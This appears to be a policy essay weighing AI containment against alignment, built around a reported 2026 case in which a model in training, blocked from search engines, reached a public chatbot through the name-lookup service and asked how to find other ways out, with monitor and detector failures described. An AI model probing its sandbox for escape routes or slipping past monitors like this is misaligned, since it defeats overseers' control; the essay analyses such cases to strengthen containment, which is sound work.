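A developer can limit what a model reaches without first making the model trustworthy. Zinner (2026), in *What Would It Take to Restart?*, describes the escape of an OpenAI model on 20 September, a case where this would have helped. OpenAI had given the model, which was still in training, some clues from a public blog post and asked it to identify the author. When the sandbox blocked its connections to search engines, the model looked for other network services and found it could reach a public chatbot through the system that looks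 up website names. It tested the route by asking for the capital of France. After getting an answer, it sent 18 more questions, four of them about how to search the web, fetch websites or find another way out.

OpenAI says its training already penalised this behaviour correctly. The model did it anyway, and OpenAI decided not to resume training it. If the route had been closed, the penalty's failure would not have mattered.

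Hardly anyone would have thought a puzzle about a blogger was a dangerous task. A closed connection stays closed whatever the model would use it for, so it protects even when nobody predicted the reason. But containment protects less well against routes that nobody predicted, such as the name service. This is therefore a stronger argument for removing connections than for filtering them.

Barriers can also be useful when far from perfect. Suppose an agent keeps trying to get out, and each attempt has a 50% chance of success. After each failure, staff have a 50% chance of noticing and shutting the agent down. The agent then gets out 67% of the time. If a better barrier cuts its chance per attempt to 10%, it gets out only 18% of the time, partly because staff have more failures to notice. If nobody ever notices a failure, the agent eventually gets out in both cases.

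In September, OpenAI's monitor detected a model's internet requests within 15 minutes. But when staff reviewed the logs, they found other requests whose seriousness the monitor had underestimated. It had sometimes treated a useless reply as a sign that the model had not reached the internet, when any reply from outside meant that it had.

Partial alignment has value too, since a model that attempts half as many break-ins is half as dangerous, other things being equal. But containment is easier to check than alignment. A tester can find out in minutes whether a program in the sandbox can open a given website, whereas a model that behaves well in every test may still behave differently elsewhere.

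### Suleyman's broader argument

The best-known call for containment is *The Coming Wave* (2023) by Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and later became chief executive of Microsoft AI. He uses the word to mean society's ability to control powerful technologies, mainly AI and synthetic biology, so sandboxing is only a small part of it. Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025), reviewing the book in a US military journal, say his version of containment includes regulation, better technical safety, new forms of ownership and governance, and more accountability and transparency.

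In *AI's Wave*, another review, Mitcham and Fuchs note that Suleyman spends three-quarters of the book arguing that containment is not possible before turning to why it must be possible. He thinks AI is hard to control because it is cheap, improves quickly and has uses almost everywhere. He also thinks inventors lose control of their inventions. In *FROM THE PAGE* (2025), an extract from the book, he says the makers of the atomic bomb could no more prevent its later use in a war than Henry Ford could prevent car crashes.

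Suleyman's ten steps begin with an "Apollo program on AI safety and biosafety". He suggests legally requiring frontier AI companies to spend a fixed share of their research and development budgets on safety, perhaps at least 20%. Other steps include audits, export controls to slow development, and treaties. When the book came out, he told Axios (*AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman*, 2023) that he would rather act too early and slow some innovation than delay regulation.

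Suleyman did not expect anything like the July 2026 break-in, however. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Mustafa Suleyman getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, he said that the near-term danger was people misusing models and that the danger from models acting on their own was about a decade away. He called the idea of a model getting out of the box a distraction. He was talking about mass harm, which the July break-in did not cause, so he may still prove right. But someone who shared his forecast in 2023 had little reason to spend heavily on sandboxes, even if they had read a book arguing for containment.

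Mitcham and Fuchs find many of his proposals "deeply naive and unrealistic". They argue that landing on the Moon was a hard problem with a clear goal, while making AI safe across many countries looks more like ending poverty. This is a good objection to the programme as a whole but a much weaker one to its narrowest part, because keeping every program in a sandbox off the internet is a goal that engineers can test. Khooshabeh and Underwood object that no single state can contain technologies that almost anyone could eventually use. This objection also applies mainly to the spread of AI, since a developer can fix its own sandbox without a treaty.

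### The case for leaving the priority low

A fully contained model can't do most of the work that people want from an agent, and the more access it needs, the less containment can contribute to safety. Money spent on alignment improves a model's behaviour wherever it is used. The best reply to this argument is that access can be narrow. An agent that books trains needs access to a timetable and a payment page, but not to a hospital's servers. Narrow permissions still take effort to set up, and they work poorly for agents whose tasks change every hour.

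Isolation can also make tests less informative. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that AI developers are debating whether to allow live internet access in hacking tests, which makes the tests more realistic but lets models reach real systems. A developer could run the test offline first, then briefly online with somebody watching and ready to stop it. The offline version might miss some abilities, but if a model does serious damage to imitation targets, the developer already has most of the information it needs.

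Openly released models are a harder problem for advocates of containment. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run it without a sandbox, and the developer can't recall the copies. Suleyman said in the 2023 interview that he expected open models to stay two to three years behind the frontier for at least five years. If that is roughly right, open models would match a frontier model's abilities within a few years, even if that model were perfectly contained.

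A few years would help defenders if they used the time. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* argues that AI is giving defenders new ways to fix old weaknesses, but that the time to do so is limited. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends safety tests and risk thresholds for open models, along with investment in public readiness, so that openness is possible where society can manage the risk. Containment is also part of this plan, because a developer has to test a model before deciding whether to publish it, and testing is the last stage at which it can still decide not to.

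Another argument against prioritising containment is that a developer that isolates its models when its competitors don't may fall behind. Suleyman used a related argument in 2023 to defend his company's large training runs, saying that the incentives to build such models were overwhelming and that others would build them anyway. But this is a reason to keep building, which a company can do while it disconnects a package store. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 took up 25 days, which may matter in a close race but would hardly decide most races. The argument is stronger against an air gap around all research, because the losses would continue for as long as the rule did. A common rule would remove the disadvantage only among the developers it covered.

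Some people accept that containment failed in 2026 but think ordinary engineering can fix it. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that Meta's Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, did not sign an open letter calling for stricter containment that October. He attributes the incidents mainly to engineering failures and does not see them as signs of existential risk. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, similarly told the journalist Ezra Klein that developers should find the cause, repair it, improve their process, and not ship products they can't control.

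The letter's signatories partly agree. According to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*, they describe some of the incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". LeCun's view is therefore a reason to doubt that containing today's models needs a new science. But it hardly justifies spending less on containment, because careful spending on engineering can reduce engineering failures.

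### Three ways to reduce the risk

A simple model helps to compare these arguments. For harm to occur, a model has to attempt something harmful, containment has to fail, and nobody must stop the harm afterwards:

risk = chance of a harmful attempt × chance that containment fails × chance that nobody stops the harm

Alignment mainly reduces the first factor and containment the second. Monitoring, incident response and better-defended outside systems reduce the third. If the chances for one training run are 10%, 50% and 50%, the risk is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5%. Halving any one factor reduces the risk to 1.25%.

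The developer in this example should decide where to invest by comparing the cost of halving each rate, even though containment's failure rate is five times the rate of harmful attempts. Suppose halving the attempts would cost $100 million, halving the containment failures $20 million and halving the failures to stop harm $40 million (all invented figures). The developer should begin with containment and then improve its response. Together these would cost $60 million and reduce the risk to about 0.6%, which is lower than it could get by spending $100 million on alignment.

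Halving containment failures a second time will probably cost more than halving them the first time, because developers can begin with cheap measures, such as disconnecting an unnecessary service, before expensive ones, such as giving every agent its own physical machine. Once the next improvement in containment costs more than an equal improvement in safety from other work, the money should go to the other work. So a developer that has neglected containment should probably start there, and one that has already made the cheap improvements may do better to spend on alignment. No developer has published the costs needed to work out when to switch.

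The answer also changes if the factors affect each other or if containment covers only part of the risk. The last three columns of the table show the risk after halving one factor.

| Situation | Risk at first | Half the attempts | Half the containment failures | Half the failures to stop harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The factors are independent | 2.5% | 1.25% | 1.25% | 1.25% |
| A model that gets out can always disable the response | 5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 5% |
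| Four-fifths of the risk arises after release, where containment does not apply | 2.5% | 1.25% | 2.25% | 1.25% |
| Tighter containment leads the developer to run tests with twice as many harmful attempts | 2.5% | 1.25% | 2.5% | 1.25% |

In the second row, the chance that nobody stops the harm rises to 100% once containment has failed. Improving the response is then useless unless the developer puts it beyond the model's reach, and containment becomes more important.

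All three factors can also depend on a model's ability. Suppose that half of a developer's models are weak. They attempt harm 2% of the time, and containment and the response each fail against them 10% of the time. For the other half, which are strong, the figures are 18%, 90% and 90%. The averages are still 10%, 50% and 50%, but the average risk is now 7.3%, almost three times the original figure, and nearly all of it comes from the strong models. A barrier that stopped every weak model would reduce the average rate of containment failure from 50% to 45%, but the risk would stay at about 7.3%. A developer should therefore judge its barriers by how well they contain its most capable models.

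The third row is the best argument for giving containment a low priority. If most of the risk comes from products and openly released models, halving the containment failures reduces the total by only 10%, while halving the attempts still reduces it by 50%. If four-fifths of the risk arose before release, halving the containment failures would reduce the total by 40%.

Nobody knows how much of the risk arises before release and how much after. The break-ins described earlier happened during training and testing, which suggests that the share before release is not negligible, but a count of incidents doesn't measure how much harm each one did or could have done. A model can also learn from one leak during training to look for others, so better containment during training might reduce its attempts to find leaks after release.

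### False security

The last row of the table covers a different worry, that people who trust an enclosure will do more dangerous things inside it. Halving containment failures brings no gain in safety if it also doubles the number of harmful attempts, but if attempts rise by only half, the risk still falls from 2.5% to about 1.9%.

Containment can lead to more dangerous work, which isn't always bad. Level 4 laboratories exist so that biologists can study viruses too dangerous to handle anywhere else, and the rules agreed at Asilomar let suspended experiments resume. OpenAI likewise needed a contained environment to measure the upper limit of its models' hacking ability. Containment becomes harmful when people trust it more than the evidence justifies.

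OpenAI's safety case for the September run assumed that the model could not access the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Zinner reports that the company also had a detector for unusual name lookups but had configured it to ignore the environment where the run took place. The monitor's alert should have stopped the run automatically but did not. This failure left people confused about whether the run should have stopped, which helps explain why it went on for so long.

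Trust in the sandbox may have made these other precautions seem less urgent, but the same mistakes could have come from haste or poor communication. No study seems to have examined whether AI developers take more risks when they believe their containment is good. A sensible precaution is to write each safety case as though the first barrier had already failed, and to specify who or what would stop the run. OpenAI's public summary of its September safety case covered prevention and detection but not shutdown, though the internal version may have covered it.

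### What more investment could buy

The letter that LeCun did not sign contains the most direct proposal for containment. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* reports 463 signatories from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They want organisations to air-gap models with hacking skills by default. An international body would then set standards for methods that allow more access and record containment failures. Air-gapping would have blocked the route that OpenAI's agents took in July, because the package store could not have connected to the internet.

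The signatories do not estimate the cost of their recommendations. The main burden on developers would probably be slower research, while the proposed body would need staff and the cooperation of governments. CNA reports that the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, thinks the existing AI Act is sufficient for the risks from rogue AI systems. The body could build on a scale for grading sandboxes published by georgebuilds, which TechRadar describes as still under community review.

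Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body modelled on the private organisation that polices Wall Street firms. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, AI developers would fund the body and would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan. But a check before release would not have covered the research model behind most of the July break-in, which is the same gap as in OpenAI's 2025 rulebook. TechCentral also notes that Hassabis does not explain how a US-based body would get Chinese developers to take part.

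Outside inspectors could examine the containment itself. Suleyman includes audits among his ten steps, and Huang says he welcomes third-party auditors. In the 2023 interview, Suleyman preferred commercial security testers to academics, because an academic might later take a developer's secrets to a competitor, whereas a testing firm would lose business if it leaked them. Neither gives a price, but inspection need not take many people. Three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI after the July break-in, a total of 18 person-days. They had more difficulty getting access to records. Zinner asks whether auditors will be able to examine the evidence before a company decides to restart a run. An inspection after the restart could only help the next run.

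The signatories also want organisations to report containment failures to the international body, which would eventually publish them. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, makes a narrower recommendation, that Congress pass a law on transparency and incident reporting for AI systems that automate AI research. Reports take little effort to write, but a company that must publish every failure may look for fewer of them, so a law would have to punish concealment more heavily than failure. Canada's mandatory reports revealed many more laboratory infections than public sources did, which suggests that a voluntary system can miss many incidents.

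Reporting is also easier to justify than an air gap if the danger turns out to be small. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, sets out criteria for policies that governments can adopt under uncertainty. Two of these are that a policy should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks prove unlikely, and that it should not put more cautious developers at a disadvantage. A reporting rule that applied to every developer could meet both criteria. A permanent air gap for all research would probably fail the first, though an air gap used only for short hacking tests might meet it.

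Developers could share the expense of such an air gap by building one well-isolated facility for their most dangerous tests. No public estimate of the facility's cost seems to exist. The industry already has some experience of relying on a common supplier. TechRadar's *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?*, by an executive at an IT services company, traces three of four incidents that summer to the testing firm Irregular. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Irregular said the incidents its customers disclosed all came from the same fault in one test scenario.

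Suppose three developers each build their own test environment, and each environment has an independent 10% chance of a serious mistake. There is a 27% chance that at least one environment has such a mistake. If the developers share one environment with the same 10% chance, a mistake is less likely but affects all three, so the expected number of affected developers is still 0.3. Sharing reduces the expected harm only if the developers use the savings to make the shared environment safer than their own would have been. SC Media's columnist argues that testing contracts should also cover the underlying infrastructure, so that a tester who later finds a mistake can tell each customer whether their runs used the faulty setup.

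Proposals for research funding vary enormously. The Institute for Progress wants at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing centre. An actual Apollo programme would cost more than a thousand times as much. Lawfare puts Apollo's share of the US economy at about 0.4% a year, or $100 billion today. PYMNTS's *Top AI researchers demand one third of funding for AI safety regulation* reports that in 2023 a group including three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, asked companies and governments to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. A company that spent $10 billion a year on research would have to set aside $2 billion under Suleyman's rule and about $3.3 billion under the group's.

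Huang would go further. He told Klein that Nvidia devotes 10 to 20% of the company to design and 80% to verification, while AI developers do roughly the reverse. He would not be surprised if proper testing multiplied the computing power needed to develop a model by ten. Nvidia sells the chips this would require, so he has a financial interest in the conclusion. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) recommends enough public and private investment for safety research to keep pace with AI's abilities. It also reports that revenues from frontier models had grown by over 400% in a year, so a safety budget would have had to grow more than fivefold to remain the same share of revenue.

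These funding proposals cover AI safety in general, or at least much more than containment. A company could spend the full 20% or one-third on alignment and leave its sandboxes unchanged. It could also relabel ordinary product testing as safety research. Unless regulators inspected its accounts, a fixed share could be as hard to check as OpenAI's pledge to its superalignment team.
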